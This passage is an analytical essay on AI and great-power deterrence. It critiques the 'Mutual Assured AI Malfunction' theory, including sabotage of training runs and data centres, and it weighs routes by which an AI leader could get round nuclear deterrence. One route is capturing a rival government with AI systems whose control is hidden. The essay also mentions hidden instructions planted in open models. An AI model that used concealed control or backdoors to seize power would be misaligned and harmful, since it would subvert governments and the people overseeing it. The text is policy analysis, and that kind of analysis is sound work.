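*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would act before such a gap opened, disabling the project of any state that came close to building a superintelligence it could use to dominate the rest. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already exists. Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, attack the power or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb them. Burying data centres to protect them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Each state should therefore expect its bid for dominance to fail, which gives it a reason not to make one.

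Pimpale agrees that rivals could try sabotage, but thinks it works only if they act early. Once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI, it can keep copies in many places, and rivals cannot remove them by sabotaging the next training run. Rivals therefore have to recognise the danger while the work still looks like ordinary commercial research. Spies and inspections, which *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, might help, but the most useful evidence about an AI's abilities comes from tests that its owner can run in private.

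The theory also relies on sabotage both to deter rivals and to disrupt their work secretly, and these aims conflict. A threat must be well known to deter anyone, but quiet sabotage works best when the victim blames bad luck. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares such operations to Stuxnet, but that precedent is not very encouraging, because Natanz produced more enriched uranium while its centrifuges were breaking than it had before, and Iran carried on. Because a training run's results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, it may be easier to spoil than a centrifuge plant, but the saboteur may also find it hard to tell whether the attack worked.

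Bombing a data centre is more reliable, but the leader will probably have nuclear weapons too, so the threat of retaliation that protects the laggard would also protect the leader's data centres. Winter-Levy observes that governments know what a nuclear war would be like but have little idea what losing an AI race would be like. A cautious government might well choose to lose the race rather than risk a nuclear war.

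Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a leader than to stop it. Even so, seven months of spoiled training runs would let a rival that is seven months behind catch up.

### Ways round the deterrent

A nuclear arsenal protects a country against threats that its leaders recognise and are willing to die resisting. An actor with much better AI might try to avoid posing such a threat.

The leader could take what it wants in small steps. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists this as one of three ways past a nuclear deterrent, along with a splendid first strike and a complete defence. The rival never retaliates because no single loss is worth a nuclear war. The leader would need to predict how a particular government will react to each step, and AI has so far been worse at such forecasts than at ordinary ones. The leader would also need to be right every time. If each step carries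 a 1% risk of nuclear war, 20 steps carry a combined risk of 18%.

Alternatively, the leader could build the satellites and interceptors openly. Pimpale thinks a rival that saw no hope of surviving a war might give in without one. This would spare a great many lives, but the leader would need all the hardware, and a rival watching the construction would have years to respond.

Capturing a government from within removes the need to disable its nuclear arsenal, since missile submarines cannot be used to retaliate against a coup. Tens of thousands of nuclear warheads did not prevent the Soviet Union from breaking up in December 1991. But no foreign power took control of Moscow as a result, and Russia kept the weapons.

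To capture a rival's government with AI, an attacker would have to get its systems into the offices where decisions are made, hide its control over them, and have enough officials and soldiers follow the resulting orders. A company may be able to do this at home, where ministers already use its products. A hostile foreign government is a much harder target. Pimpale expects Russia to avoid relying on another country's commercial AI for its armed forces because of the security risk, and to use freely available models that are several years old instead. Those models could also contain hidden instructions, but their makers would have had to plant them years in advance, in files that anyone can download and examine.

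Economic dependence could give a leader leverage over another country without deception. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the number of advanced AI chips a country has may come to determine its economic power, because chips could then do the work of skilled employees. A leader that supplied the AI behind another country's banks, hospitals and factories could threaten to switch it off. The threat would work only if the customer could not replace the service in time and the leader controlled the chips or models a competitor would need to offer a replacement. The customer would also have to let itself become that dependent, which a nuclear rival has strong reason to avoid.

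A government may also defy a supplier it depends on. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas. After invading Ukraine the following year, it cut off most of its pipeline deliveries, and prices soared. European governments found other suppliers, spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting their citizens from the cost, and kept sending weapons to Ukraine.
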